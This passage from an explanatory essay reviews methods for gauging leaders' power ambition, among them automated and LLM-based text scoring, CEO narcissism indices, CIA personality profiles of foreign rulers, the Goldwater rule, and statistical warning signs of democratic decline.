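| Automated Motive Coder | 125 | 64 | 189 | 0.61 |
| Models from *Automatic implicit motive codings* | 147 | 83 | 230 | 0.65 |

Ring helped build the tool that did best, but he published the code, so anyone can rerun the test. For power, none of the three tools reaches the 0.85 required of human coders. The totals matter most for scoring a leader, and one tool finds 40% more power imagery than another in the same sentences. That gap is bigger than the one between an average president's inaugural address and an address that would score 60 on Winter's formula. The Automated Motive Coder gets the total exactly right, but only because its errors cancel out: it misses 64 power sentences and wrongly flags 64 others.

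Ring reports that all three tools agree less well with human coders on political speeches than on picture stories, which made up most of their training data. ELECTRA also handles idioms and metaphors poorly, and politicians use many of both. Ring advises researchers to code part of any new kind of text by hand and check the scores against it before trusting the software with the rest. For AI company chiefs, this would mean having trained people score a sample of podcast and conference interviews first.

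### Asking a chatbot to read politicians

A general-purpose language model can also score text from written instructions, without special training. Birkenmaier and Lechner (2025), in *Measuring Politicians' Public Personality Traits Using Computational Text Analysis*, compared this approach with older methods on two broad traits, agency (the drive to get ahead) and communion (the drive to get along with others). Their definition of agency is close to a power motive because it draws on survey items such as "power-hungry, claims leadership" and "a born leader".

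They collected statements that 46 leading German politicians made between 2017 and 2024, and drew 15,000 sentences each from interviews, Facebook posts and parliamentary speeches. Three people labelled 1,000 sentences as agency, communion or neither. Agreement among them ranged from 0.70 to 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, which researchers generally consider acceptable. Birkenmaier and Lechner then tested each method on 600 labelled sentences, split evenly among the three labels. The scores below combine how many of the right sentences a method finds with how often its labels are correct, and 1 is perfect:

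| Method | Best score on the evenly split test |
|---|---|
| Prompting DeepSeek-V3 | 0.77 |
| Prompting GPT-4o | 0.76 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, a smaller language model trained on the labelled sentences | 0.70 |
| Support vector machine, an older method based on word counts | 0.63 |
| Prompting Llama 3-8B | about 0.60 |

DeepSeek-V3 also passed a simpler test of 18 sentences with obvious answers, including survey items and their opposites. These models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better. But when people disagree about the right label, it is hard to show that any model is much more accurate than they are.

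An evenly split test also makes the task look easier than it is, because it removes the base-rate problem. Of the 1,000 ordinary sentences, only 6% contained a clear sign of either trait, and only about 26 sentences showed agency. A model that found 77% of those would catch 20. If it also wrongly flagged 3% of the other 974, it would add 29 mistakes, and most of the sentences it labeled as agency would be mislabeled.

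Birkenmaier and Lechner also scored the debate between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris on 10 September 2024, after translating the transcript into German. They expected Trump to signal more agency. Among sentences that showed either trait, 63% of Trump's showed agency, compared with 41% of Harris's. But only about 10% of Trump's 655 sentences showed either trait, compared with about 23% of Harris's 320, so agency appeared in roughly 6% of all his sentences and 9% of hers. Who signaled more agency therefore depends on which sentences are counted, and neither count is obviously right because Trump's sentences were shorter.

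Any such count describes how the candidates presented themselves. Birkenmaier and Lechner say that a politician's words reflect both personality and strategic self-presentation, and that nobody can determine how much each contributes. This does not affect their purpose, which is to measure the impression voters receive, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know whether the speaker desires power.

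In *Making Uncertainty Visible*, Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how much one result from the German data, that politicians from left-leaning parties express more communion, depended on the researchers' choices. They reran the analysis with 960 combinations of reasonable choices about the model, instructions, training data, sample and statistics. Most estimates pointed in the original direction, but the size of the relationship depended heavily on the model. When they took an equal number of sentences from each party, most estimates were too uncertain to rule out no relationship.

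Some models also failed to give usable answers. Teuken, a language model that the team ran on its own machines, failed on more than half of the sentences in every version of the analysis. The failures were spread unevenly across the parties, so dropping those sentences could distort the comparison. The old word-count method never failed this way and performed well compared with the newer models. Linde and colleagues left out DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o because they could not count on reproducing results from commercial services. They also studied only communion and how it varied with a party's political position, not the scores of individual politicians. A score for one person's agency rests on much less text, so it can change more when an analyst switches models.

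### Measuring chief executives

Business researchers face a similar problem, because chief executives seldom agree to fill in personality questionnaires. Hill, White and Wallace (2014), in *Unobtrusive measurement of psychological constructs in organizational research*, review ways to measure people without their help, using sources that range from letters to shareholders to the contents of their offices. They argue that these methods have an advantage because people who do not know they are being measured cannot change their answers. This applies to a private diary but much less to a call with investors, where a chief executive may not know that a psychologist is listening and still choose words carefully.

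Investor calls are nonetheless among the best sources of unscripted business speech, at least once the questions begin. *Using content analysis to study executive personality on a large-scale* (Harrison, 2016) used interviews and these calls to score 6,808 chief executives of large American companies from 2001 to 2012. The scores came from Personality Recognizer, software that estimates the "Big Five" traits of extraversion, neuroticism, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness. Its developers had trained it on about 2,000 essays by psychology students and on recordings of 96 students in daily life.

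Harrison reports that the software's scores explained 10% to 25% of the variance in personality ratings from surveys, equivalent to correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5. That may be enough to compare thousands of executives, but it leaves most of the differences between individuals unexplained. Scores were also unstable until the software had roughly 10,000 words from a speaker. The heads of the big AI companies have easily said that much in public, but more words cannot fix the problem that the software was trained on students. None of the five traits is a power motive. Extraversion comes closest, because Harrison's definition includes a desire to be dominant, but it also includes being sociable and cheerful.

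Other researchers have focused on narcissism, here meaning an inflated view of oneself and a need for others to confirm it. This is a personality trait that everyone has to some degree, and a high score is not a diagnosis. The best-known index comes from Chatterjee and Hambrick (2007), who studied 111 chief executives of American computer companies in *It's All about Me*. They combined five signs:

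- how prominently the chief executive's photograph appears in the annual report
- how prominently the company's press releases mention him or her
- how often he or she says "I", "me" and "my" in interviews, compared with "we", "us" and "our"
- how far his or her cash pay exceeds that of the second-highest-paid executive
- the same gap for other kinds of pay, such as shares

Companies whose CEOs scored higher changed strategy more often, made more and larger acquisitions, and had more extreme results, both good and bad. On average they performed no better or worse than the others.

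Each sign has ordinary explanations. A communications team may choose the photograph, and a board sets the pay. A founder who already owns a tenth of the company may take a salary of one dollar and so look modest on the fourth sign. The evidence for pronouns is especially weak. *Narcissism and the Use of Personal Pronouns Revisited* (Carey and colleagues, 2015) compared 4,811 people's use of "I" and similar words with their scores on narcissism questionnaires and found a correlation of about 0.02, or practically none. Combining several signs helps if they mislead for different reasons, but it helps less at a company where one powerful founder approves the photographs, the press releases and the pay.

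Even a perfect measure of narcissism would not measure power ambition. A narcissistic chief executive might be satisfied with magazine covers and a huge bonus, and someone with no interest in admiration could still quietly arrange never to be removed.

### Narcissism and long wars

Presidents have left enough of a record for biographers to rate their personalities directly. In *Leader Narcissism, Inflated Self-Image Maintenance, and War Duration*, Harden used ratings of the 19 presidents who served between 1897 and 2009. Experts who had written books on each president had completed a questionnaire of more than 200 items about him, and Harden combined the answers that go with narcissism, such as high assertiveness and low modesty. Grabmeier (2022) reports in *US presidential narcissism linked to longer wars* that the eight presidents with above-average scores spent an average of 613 days at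 war, compared with 136 for the 11 with below-average scores.

Harden argues that narcissistic leaders will not leave a war until they can call it a victory. He contrasts Richard Nixon, who kept escalating in Vietnam, with Dwight Eisenhower, who inherited the Korean War and ended it within months.

The averages depend on a handful of presidents. These five account for 90% of all the days at war:

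| President | Narcissism (0 is average) | Days at war |
|---|---|---|
| Lyndon Johnson | 2.17 | 1,443 |
| Richard Nixon | 1.41 | 1,468 |
| Franklin Roosevelt | 0.90 | 1,222 |
| Woodrow Wilson | 0.53 | 573 |
| Harry Truman | −0.54 | 1,063 |

Johnson and Nixon fought the same war, in Vietnam, and without them the more narcissistic group's average falls from 613 days at war to 332. Without Truman, the less narcissistic group's average drops to 44 days. Theodore Roosevelt had the second-highest narcissism score but spent no days at war as president. The database counts only wars between states, so it records just 120 days for George W. Bush, although American troops fought in Afghanistan and Iraq for most of his presidency.

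Time in office does not explain the gap. The more narcissistic presidents spent about 25% of their terms at war on average, against about 6% for the others. The link also held when Harden controlled for terrain, the balance of power and several other causes of long wars. But the study covered only 11 wars, and the link was no longer significant at the 5% level in many versions of a second statistical model that makes fewer assumptions. The experts, like the historians who rate presidents' greatness, also knew how each presidency had turned out. They were told to describe each man as he was five years before taking office, but it is hard to set aside later events, such as the Vietnam War when rating Johnson's modesty.

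Fighting a long war is also different from refusing to give up power. Johnson, the most narcissistic president on this measure, announced in March 1968 that he would not run for another term, and he left office the following January.

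## Intelligence agencies' profiles of foreign rulers

Intelligence agencies can use spies, diplomats and intercepted messages as well as speeches and biographies, so they ought to know more about foreign rulers than academics do. The best-documented profiling unit is one at the CIA that the psychiatrist Jerrold Post started as a pilot programme in 1965 and led for 21 years. It became the Center for the Analysis of Personality and Political Behavior. It mainly helped presidents negotiate and handle crises, so it mostly studied how to deal with rulers who already held power.

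### How analysts build a profile

The unit started with classified reports, published biographies, and press and television profiles. Post found even flattering authorized biographies useful, because comparing them with unauthorized ones showed how a leader wanted to be seen. Analysts then sent questions to embassies and interviewed officials who had spent time with the leader. Post considered these interviews especially rich. Ambassadors regularly reported on weapons purchases and economic plans but rarely wrote down what a ruler was like to negotiate with, and much of that knowledge was lost when an administration left office. A regional expert worked on each profile with a psychologist or psychiatrist, which reduced the risk of mistaking a local custom for a personal quirk.

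Next, the analysts wrote a life history to identify events that had shaped the leader's attitudes. They also described the leader's present personality, including moods, close relationships and behaviour under stress. Post adapted both parts from the case studies that psychiatrists write about patients, although he thought most political leaders were psychologically normal. He also asked whether each leader had wanted office to wield power, to earn a place in history or just to enjoy the position. Wikipedia's *Leadership analysis* reproduces his outline, which has dozens of headings, from grandparents to drinking habits, but none directly about whether the leader would give up power.

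A profile ends with forecasts. These are often conditional ("if this happens, the leader will probably do that") because no analyst can know what circumstances the leader will face. Post thought the best guide was how the leader had behaved in similar circumstances before.

Interpreting the life history is the least reliable step. As a child, Indira Gandhi, later prime minister of India, repeatedly marched toy soldiers into a fire. Post suggests that this hinted at her lifelong taste for conflict, and perhaps even at her assassination. But many children play at war, and her game is remembered only because she became famous. Post also links the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat's decision to negotiate with Israel in the early 1990s to an air crash and emergency brain surgery, which reminded him that his time was limited. That may be right, but Arafat's organization had also lost money and allies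 after siding with Iraq in the Gulf War, which would have pushed even a healthy leader towards a deal.

### Forecasts of style

The unit's most famous success came in 1978, when President Carter invited Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, and Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, to peace talks at Camp David. Carter visited the CIA that August and asked to be "steeped in the personalities of Begin and Sadat" (Post 1979, *Personality Profiles in Support of the Camp David Summit*). The unit wrote three papers. One described Begin as increasingly rigid and oppositional. Another, "Sadat's Nobel Prize Complex", described Sadat as increasingly preoccupied with his place in history. The third discussed how to negotiate with two such different men at once.

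These papers rested on years of observation. Former secretary of state Henry Kissinger had often broken deadlocks on technical points by appealing to Sadat's long-range goals, and the analysts concluded that Sadat would concede details if he thought he would get what he wanted overall. Begin, by contrast, loved details, and in a memoir of his time as a Soviet prisoner he described arguing with his jailers about fine points of Soviet law. The analysts also noticed that Sadat was saying "I" much more often, although the 2015 study of pronouns by Carey and colleagues suggests that this is very weak evidence of narcissism.

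Carter used the contrast to plan the talks. He acted as a go-between and kept the two leaders mostly apart. After 13 days they reached an agreement that led to a peace treaty the following year. Carter said he "wouldn't change a word" of the profiles.

That praise comes from one reader, who had studied the profiles beforehand and may have seen what they had led him to expect. Nobody knows how the talks would have gone without them. A few months earlier, one senior official had concluded from the same contrast that the two leaders should never be in the same room, so even an accurate description did not settle what to do. The biggest question was whether Begin, who had spent his career in opposition, was able to compromise, and the unit could not answer it in its first study of him. At Camp David he agreed to return the Sinai Peninsula to Egypt.

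An earlier effort also concentrated on style. In 1960 the CIA had about 20 psychiatrists, psychologists and physicians study films, speeches and interviews of the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Bryant Wedge, a psychiatrist on the panel, summarized their findings for President Kennedy before the Vienna summit of 1961. He described Khrushchev as an impulsive, optimistic opportunist who could tolerate disagreement, and said it was pointless to try to persuade him. In Vienna, Kennedy soon began arguing with Khrushchev about ideology, and he told a reporter afterwards that the meeting had been the roughest thing in his life. Wedge's advice looks good in hindsight, but he never learned who had read it.

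### Forecasts of intention

A ruler's dislike of details does not show whether he will start a war or step down, so some profiles also try to predict his decisions. The earliest well-known attempt is a secret study of Adolf Hitler that the psychoanalyst Walter Langer wrote for American intelligence in 1943. Langer and three researchers searched the published record, and he interviewed people in the United States and Canada who had known Hitler. He considered several ways Hitler's career might end, including assassination, insanity and death in battle, and judged the most plausible to be suicide, which is how Hitler died in April 1945.

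Langer deserves credit for this forecast, which he made about two years in advance. However, some of the biography was poor, and he took seriously a rumour that Hitler's grandfather was a Rothschild, for which historians have found no good evidence. He was also predicting how a dictator would react to defeat, ten years after Hitler had destroyed every check on his power. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether a profiler could have predicted in 1932 that he would do so.

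Post's forecasts about Saddam Hussein, the ruler of Iraq, are specific enough to compare with events. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and the United Nations authorized force if its troops did not leave by 15 January 1991. In *Explaining Saddam* (1990), his testimony to Congress in December 1990, Post rejected the popular label "madman of the Middle East" and described a shrewd calculator who could reverse course when a plan failed. He made further forecasts in his 2003 book and, after Saddam's capture, in an interview published as *Former CIA Profiler* (Gwertzman and Post, 2003).

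| When | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| December 1990 | Saddam will leave Kuwait only if he can keep his power and dignity | He stayed until a military coalition drove his army out |
| December 1990 | He does not want to be a martyr and puts survival first | He accepted a ceasefire in 1991, and soldiers captured him alive in 2003 |
| December 1990 | If cornered, he may use any weapon he has | He burned Kuwait's oil wells and fired missiles at Israel, but did not use chemical weapons |
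| Before the 2003 invasion | With his back to the wall, he will probably try to use chemical or biological weapons | He had no stockpiles of them |
| December 2003 | He will recover his defiance and use his trial as a platform | He did |

The Kuwait forecast is hard to disprove. If Saddam withdrew, he must have believed that he could keep his power and dignity, and if he stayed, he must have doubted it. Post also told Congress that Saddam had almost certainly received the message that he must leave or face war, and was looking for a way out. That claim was easier to disprove, and Saddam did not take a way out. In February 1991, during the war, the Los Angeles Times, in *TV and the Gulf War*, questioned the value of Post's diagnosis, given how badly the White House had failed to predict Saddam's actions.

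Post later explained that cheering Palestinian crowds had inflated Saddam's self-importance and that his own speeches had made retreat dishonourable. Saddam also doubted that the Americans would stop at the Iraqi border even if he withdrew, which could have persuaded a much humbler ruler to stay in Kuwait.

The 1990 forecast about chemical weapons was more accurate than it looks. According to PBS (2004), Charles Duelfer, the chief American weapons inspector, found that Saddam had ordered his commanders in 1991 to use such weapons if they needed them to protect Baghdad, but coalition troops never marched on the city.

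*Saddam is Iraq*, a profile that Post wrote with the historian Amatzia Baram before the 2003 invasion, treats a weapons programme as central to how Saddam understood leadership, and says that he could not fully cooperate with inspectors because he would have to reveal his remaining secrets. But Duelfer concluded that Iraq had given up its weapons in 1991 and had no stockpiles, as RFE/RL reported in *U.S. Report Concludes Iraq Had No WMD When Invaded* (2004). Post and Baram were partly right about what Saddam wanted. According to *Regime Strategic Intent*, a chapter of Duelfer's report, Saddam hoped to get sanctions lifted while keeping the ability to rebuild the weapons later.

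Saddam had also deliberately kept people guessing about whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. RFE/RL reported that his main aim was to deter Iran, and that many senior Iraqi officers did not know until late 2002 whether their country had any. A ruler would have obstructed inspectors whether he was hiding weapons or bluffing, so the obstruction was weak evidence of either.

Post's account of Saddam's character was flexible enough to yield a plausible explanation for a concealment that had not happened. In the December 2003 interview, Post said that Saddam had failed to cooperate because revealing his weapons would have contradicted the whole meaning of his life, but there were no weapons to reveal.

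### Four more rulers

The CIA's profile of Jean-Bertrand Aristide illustrates the danger of relying on bad sources. Aristide won Haiti's presidential election in 1990, and the army overthrew him the next year. In October 1993, while the Clinton administration was trying to restore him to office, a CIA official told members of Congress that he had a history of mental illness and had been treated at a Montreal hospital. Aristide denied it, and the Miami Herald reported that the hospital had no record of him as a patient. Critics suspected that some of the material had come from the officers who had overthrown him, who had an interest in making him look unfit.

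American troops returned Aristide to Haiti in 1994. Some of his supporters wanted him to stay on to make up for his years in exile, but he handed power to an elected successor in February 1996. The disputed medical claim did not help predict that he would leave on time. His second presidency ended in an armed revolt in 2004, after opponents accused him of using gangs against them, which he denied.

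American officials had too little information about Ayatollah Khomeini, the leader of Iran's revolution, and paid too little attention to what they had. In August 1978 a CIA assessment said that Iran was not in a revolutionary or even a "prerevolutionary" situation. That November the American ambassador, William Sullivan, suggested in a cable that if the shah fell, Khomeini might return to a "Gandhi-like" position, above daily politics. Khomeini came home in February 1979, and by the end of the year a new constitution had made him supreme leader, a post he held until his death in 1989.

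In lectures published in 1970, which anyone could read, Khomeini had argued that Islamic scholars should govern. Robert Jervis reviewed the failure for the CIA and found that analysts had not taken Khomeini's beliefs and religious appeal seriously enough. They first went wrong by neglecting what he had written, before they reached the harder task of interpreting his personality.

A report on China's Xi Jinping, based on a single informant, proved more accurate. In November 2009 the American embassy in Beijing sent Washington a cable describing Xi, then vice president, based on conversations with a professor who had known him since their youth. WikiLeaks later published it. The professor described Xi as exceptionally ambitious and focused on reaching the top from early on. He thought Xi could not be bought with money but might be corrupted by power, and would probably attack official corruption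 and the worship of wealth if he became leader.

Xi became party leader in 2012 and began an enormous anti-corruption campaign. In 2018 the national legislature removed the two-term limit on the presidency, and in 2022 he took a third term as party leader. The Financial Times reported that in 2018 he told foreign visitors he personally opposed lifelong rule, and state media said the change did not mean anyone would hold office for life.

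The prediction about corruption was good, but the one about power is less impressive than it seems. "Might be corrupted by power" would have fitted almost anyone about to lead a one-party state, and the cable did not predict an end to term limits. The cable also relied on one man's account of an old acquaintance whose path had diverged sharply from his own. This informant happened to be perceptive, while the people who supplied the story about Aristide's hospital treatment apparently were not reliable. A reader in Washington would have had trouble telling them apart.

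American and British intelligence agencies correctly concluded that Vladimir Putin intended to launch a full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which began on 24 February 2022. By early December 2021, American officials were saying publicly that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops, possibly early in 2022. French intelligence agencies doubted this. France's military chief later told Le Monde that they had thought Russia would lose too much by conquering Ukraine and that Putin had other options. Russia denied planning to invade, and Putin then called the attack a "special military operation" to protect people in eastern Ukraine.

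The Americans correctly judged that Putin intended to invade Ukraine, but they relied heavily on troop movements and intelligence about Russian plans, so their success is little evidence of whether personality profiling works. The French reasoned from what a sensible ruler would do. The Americans were right about Putin's intention, but many of their officials overestimated his army and expected Kyiv to fall within days.

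### What leaders notice and what agencies count

Governments read intentions in more than one way, and Yarhi-Milo's study of British and American archives tests three explanations of how they do it:

- **Behaviour:** observers look at costly acts, such as invading a country, withdrawing from one or signing a binding treaty.
- **Capabilities:** observers look at changes in the other side's military strength.
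- **Selective attention:** Yarhi-Milo's own theory about vivid impressions and prior beliefs, described earlier, applies to leaders. Intelligence agencies focus instead on what they are best at measuring, which is usually weapons.

She compared when officials' opinions changed with what each explanation predicts, and checked which evidence the officials cited. Selective attention fitted best in all three cases.

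In the 1930s, the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, and several colleagues gave weight to Hitler's private assurances and to their impressions of his tone of voice, manner and mood when they met him. The diplomat Robert Vansittart, who distrusted Germany from the start, saw hostile intent in acts that the ambassador in Berlin, Nevile Henderson, explained away.

President Carter's advisers also disagreed about the same events. His national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, thought early on that Soviet interventions abroad showed expansionist aims. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance considered the Soviet Union merely opportunistic and did not change his mind even after it invaded Afghanistan in 1979. Carter did change his mind, partly because the invasion affected him so strongly. In the 1980s, meetings with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev helped transform Ronald Reagan's view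 of Soviet intentions. Neither the meetings nor Gorbachev's costly concessions changed the view of Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger.

Intelligence agencies judged foreign rulers' intentions by counting weapons. In April 1938 the British chiefs of staff estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, but it invaded Poland in September 1939. American analysts estimated Soviet intentions mainly from the growth of the Soviet nuclear arsenal. Their reasoning was sometimes circular, because they used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate future weapons, then inferred intentions from those estimates.

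Yarhi-Milo admits that the British case is harder to interpret because the Foreign Office handled political intelligence, which gave the chiefs of staff good reason to concentrate on weapons. All three cases also involve democracies judging dictatorships. But the gap between leaders and agencies was large. She found no sign that American leaders used the main intelligence estimates to judge Soviet intentions in either Cold War case. In Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*, she argues that leaders often ignore their own experts' evaluations.

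Relying on personal impressions or counting resources would be unhelpful in judging the head of an AI company. After a friendly dinner with a chief executive, a regulator may have a strong feeling about the executive's sincerity but little evidence for it. Counting the company's computer chips would show how much power the executive might acquire, but not whether he or she would accept being overruled.

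### How good is the record?

Any success rate based on these cases would be meaningless, because almost all of the profiles are still secret. The GW Hatchet (2003) reports that Camp David was one of the few studies Post could discuss. The CIA has good reason to publicize that one, and celebrated it at the Carter presidential library in 2013, with Post as a speaker. The accompanying booklet, *President Carter and the Role of Intelligence in the Camp David Accords* (2013), includes the profiles of Sadat and Begin. Failures tend to become public through leaks, congressional fights and wars, so the known cases are probably unusually successful or unusually unsuccessful.

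Participants also tell most of the success stories. Post wrote the main accounts of Camp David, and a colleague who worked with him on Camp David and Saddam wrote Brookings' tribute, *Jerrold Post, one of the CIA's truly great innovators*, which says that his insights directly affected presidents. Both were well placed to know what happened, but insights can affect a president without being correct. *Psychiatrists, Professors, Patriots* (Tsao, 2021), a memorial article in the CIA's own journal, says, however, that doubts about the validity of personality assessments persisted among both government analysts and policymakers.

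Vague wording makes the doubts hard to settle. One study by the unit concluded that President René Barrientos of Bolivia had such a strong need to prove himself as a man that he would "likely burn himself out before his time". Shortly afterwards he flew his helicopter into a power line and died, but a heart attack, a coup or an early retirement would have fitted the forecast equally well. Post tells the story in a joking footnote about leaders who fell from power or died just as the unit was studying them.

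A fair test of the profiles would need forecasts with dates, probabilities and clear definitions of success. It would score every forecast, including those that proved wrong, and compare the results with simple guesses, such as that a ruler will keep doing what he did last year. No published study has tested the CIA's profiles this way. The known cases give some reason to trust descriptions of how a ruler negotiates, which many people can observe and check, but much less reason to trust forecasts of what a ruler will do with power in a situation he has never faced.

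### The Goldwater rule

The American Psychiatric Association's Goldwater rule gives psychiatrists outside government another reason for caution. In 1964 Fact magazine asked 12,356 American psychiatrists whether Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president, was psychologically fit for the job. Of the 2,417 who replied, 1,189 said no, and many offered colourful diagnoses without having met him. Goldwater sued and won $75,000 in punitive damages. The association adopted the rule in 1973. Its members may discuss psychiatric issues in general, but may not give a professional opinion about a public figure without examining the person and getting permission.

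Supporters of the Goldwater rule argue that a diagnosis from television is unreliable, and that a doctor's title makes it sound more reliable than it is. They also argue that the public figure has not consented and cannot easily disprove the claim, and that such diagnoses spread the idea that anyone with a mental illness is unfit for responsible work. The *Fact* survey also supports the worry about bias. Fewer than one in ten of the psychiatrists it contacted called Goldwater unfit, but the magazine announced that more than a thousand had.

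Critics reply that an examination is often less useful than the rule assumes. The psychologists Scott Lilienfeld, Joshua Miller and Donald Lynam argued in 2018 that people can mislead an interviewer, and that years of public conduct and accounts from people who know them may be better evidence of their personality. *The Dangerous Case of Donald Trump* (2017), a collection of essays by 27 mental health professionals and other experts, argued that psychiatrists have a duty to warn the public about a dangerous leader. Trump called himself "a very stable genius" and dismissed questions about his mental fitness.

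The critics have a good point about interviews, since a ruler who can fool a diplomat can probably fool a psychiatrist. But Post had classified reports and interviews with people who knew Saddam, not just television clips, and he still expected Saddam to use weapons that did not exist. The duty to warn also depends on how reliable the forecast is.

Some of Post's own work was in tension with the rule. The association has allowed psychological studies of leaders that rest on careful research and name no diagnosis, which covers much of what his unit did. But in testimony to Congress, Post described Saddam's personality as "malignant narcissism", a clinical-sounding term, though he had never examined Saddam. He defended such work as a public service when a country is deciding whether to go to war.

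Even a correct diagnosis would not help much in judging a leader's ambition for power, because such ambition is not a mental disorder and a healthy person can have it. The rule also does not stop psychiatrists, or anyone else, from recording what a leader has done to courts, elections or a board of directors.

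## Warning signs in the words and conduct of heads of state

Political scientists have compared how elected leaders treated courts, legislatures and elections in hundreds of cases. This lets them count false alarms, which nobody can do with the CIA's secret profiles. They also look at whether democracy weakened under each leader, which is closer to power ambition than wars or greatness ratings are.

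### A four-item checklist

The best-known list of signs comes from Levitsky and Ziblatt (2018), the political scientists who wrote *How Democracies Die*. They think a politician who meets even one of four criteria is cause for concern:

| Sign | Examples of what counts |
|---|---|
| Rejecting democratic rules | Proposing to cancel elections or suspend the constitution; backing a coup; refusing to accept credible election results |
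| Denying opponents' legitimacy | Calling rivals subversive or a threat to the nation's existence; baselessly calling them criminals or foreign agents |
| Tolerating violence | Having ties to militias; encouraging mob attacks; failing to condemn supporters' violence clearly |
| Readiness to curtail liberties | Supporting harsher libel or protest laws; threatening to punish critics; praising repression abroad |

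Some of these warning signs are easy to check, but others depend on the observer's politics. For example, calling a rival a criminal counts only if the charge is baseless, which supporters and opponents may judge differently.

Levitsky told GZERO Media (2018) that Donald Trump met all four criteria during the 2016 campaign, citing Trump's claims that the election was rigged and his hints that he might not accept the result. Trump denies that he threatens democracy. In July 2024, a week after a gunman wounded him, he told a rally that he "took a bullet for democracy".

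The checklist came from cases whose outcomes were already known. Levitsky and Ziblatt adapted it from Juan Linz, who studied how democracies collapse and sketched a "litmus test" for disloyal politicians in 1978. Their main examples include Hitler, who led a failed putsch ten years before he became chancellor, and Hugo Chávez, who led a failed military uprising six years before Venezuelans elected him president. Such cases show that many future autocrats displayed the signs, but calculating a likelihood ratio also requires knowing how many other politicians did.

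Levitsky and Ziblatt count 15 presidents elected in Peru, Venezuela, Bolivia and Ecuador between 1990 and 2012. Five were populist outsiders, and all five weakened democratic institutions. But that is only five people in four troubled countries, and being a populist outsider is not on the checklist. Nelson Mandela did meet an item on the checklist, because he helped found an armed group, yet he left South Africa's presidency after one term. Levitsky and Ziblatt could fairly reply that they had democracies in mind, and apartheid South Africa was not one.

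They also admit that no warning system is foolproof. Viktor Orbán governed Hungary democratically from 1998 to 2002, and they call his turn towards autocracy after 2010 a genuine surprise.

### Testing the signs on 771 election winners

Medzihorsky and Lindberg (2024), in *Walking the Talk*, ran the first large test of these ideas. They used data from V-Dem, a research institute in Gothenburg that asks experts to rate countries and parties. For each election, experts rated how far a party's leaders had committed themselves to free elections, demonized opponents, encouraged violence and disregarded minority rights. These questions closely match Levitsky and Ziblatt's checklist, except that the one on minority rights replaces their item on critics and the media. Medzihorsky and Lindberg combined the answers into an anti-pluralism index from 0 to 1. They gave commitment to elections four times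 the weight of demonization because they consider rejecting elections much worse than using harsh language.

They did not rely on official party documents, which are mostly weak evidence of what a party intends. For example, the 2017 manifesto of Germany's far-right AfD contained far more praise for democracy than the manifesto of Angela Merkel's CDU (4.08 against 0.74 on a standard measure).

The test covered 771 cases in which a party led the government after an election in a democracy between 1970 and 2018. Medzihorsky and Lindberg checked whether the country was in a period of substantial democratic decline the following year. They counted a decline as substantial if V-Dem's electoral democracy score fell by more than 10% over the period.

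| | Decline | No decline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-pluralist party won | 56 | 137 | 193 |
| Pluralist party won | 36 | 542 | 578 |
| Total | 92 | 679 | 771 |

The warning was present in 56 of the 92 declines, a hit rate of 61%. It was also present in 137 of the 679 cases without a decline, a false-alarm rate of 20%. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 3. The chance of decline was 12% overall, 29% when an anti-pluralist party won, and 6% when a pluralist party won. The warning is useful, but about seven in ten warnings were false alarms, at least in the first year.

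Two of the four ratings, weak commitment to elections and acceptance of violence, each predicted decline almost as well alone as the whole index did. Given one case that ended in decline and one that did not, either rating would rank the first higher about 77% of the time, compared with 79% for the index and 66% for a measure of populism. A comparison of two parties counts against treating any single sign as an alarm. Experts rated Britain's Conservatives in 2019 about as high for demonizing opponents as America's Republicans in 2016 (0.87 and 0.86), but much lower for weak commitment to elections. The Conservatives' index was 0.35, below the 0.43 at which Medzihorsky and Lindberg call a party anti-pluralist, and the Republicans' was 0.69.

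Hindsight may have improved the results. The experts rated parties from as far back as 1970 for a dataset published in 2020, so they usually knew what had happened next. The political scientist Erica Frantz raises this problem in a Democracy Paradox podcast interview, *Erica Frantz Says Personality Parties are Democracies’ Latest Threat* (2026). She says experts became more likely to call Turkey's leader, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, a populist as he did more to harm democracy.

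Hindsight cannot have determined all the scores, though, because the experts rated Erdoğan's party, Orbán's Fidesz and Poland's Law and Justice party as pluralist at first and anti-pluralist only later. All three parties rejected accusations that they were undermining democracy and pointed to the elections they had won. If the early scores are right, an observer who relied on the index when Erdoğan's party first won in 2002 would have felt reassured.

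The 771 cases also include governments that won re-election, so a party that was already weakening democracy could win again and count as a successful prediction. Medzihorsky and Lindberg analysed newly elected parties separately and report broadly similar results, but the 61% hit rate comes from the mixed group.

### Leaders who build their own party

Facts about a leader's career are harder to reinterpret than speeches. In *Personalism in Democracies* (2021), Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright built an index of how far one person dominates the governing party in the world's democracies from 1991 to 2020. Eight of its ten items concern the leader's career before taking office, such as years spent in the party and posts held in it. One of the most informative items is whether the leader created the party.

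Among leaders who had created their party, 8.9% presided over a steep decline in democracy, compared with 2.9% of other leaders. Party founders were also more likely to be in office when democracy collapsed (12.5% against 3.9%), although some collapses were military coups against the leader. On these figures, the likelihood ratio for party founding as a sign of steep decline is at most about 3.3, and it would be only about 2 if three leaders in ten had founded their party.

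Founders also tend to win in newer and weaker democracies, which are more likely to fail whoever is in charge. After adjusting for this and for lasting differences between countries, Frantz and colleagues still found that a one-standard-deviation rise in their index added about 1.4 percentage points to the yearly risk of steep decline. Klasnja, Hollyer and Titiunik (2023) also found, in data going back to 1950, that democracies were more likely to break down under leaders with no national political experience.

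In Venezuela, coming to power with a party of one's own creation was a false alarm for one president and an accurate warning sign for the next. Rafael Caldera founded a party to run for president in 1993, won, and left when his term ended. His successor, Chávez, also came to power with a party he had created, and Frantz and colleagues date the end of Venezuelan democracy to 2005, during his presidency.

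They give three reasons why such leaders are dangerous. Politicians in a new party have little practice at organizing against its leader, and the leader's appointees often owe their careers to him. Leaders who did not rise through an established party may also care less about democratic rules. Because only this last reason concerns what the leader wants, and the other two concern what he can get away with, founding a party may predict democratic decline even if founders are no more ambitious than anyone else.

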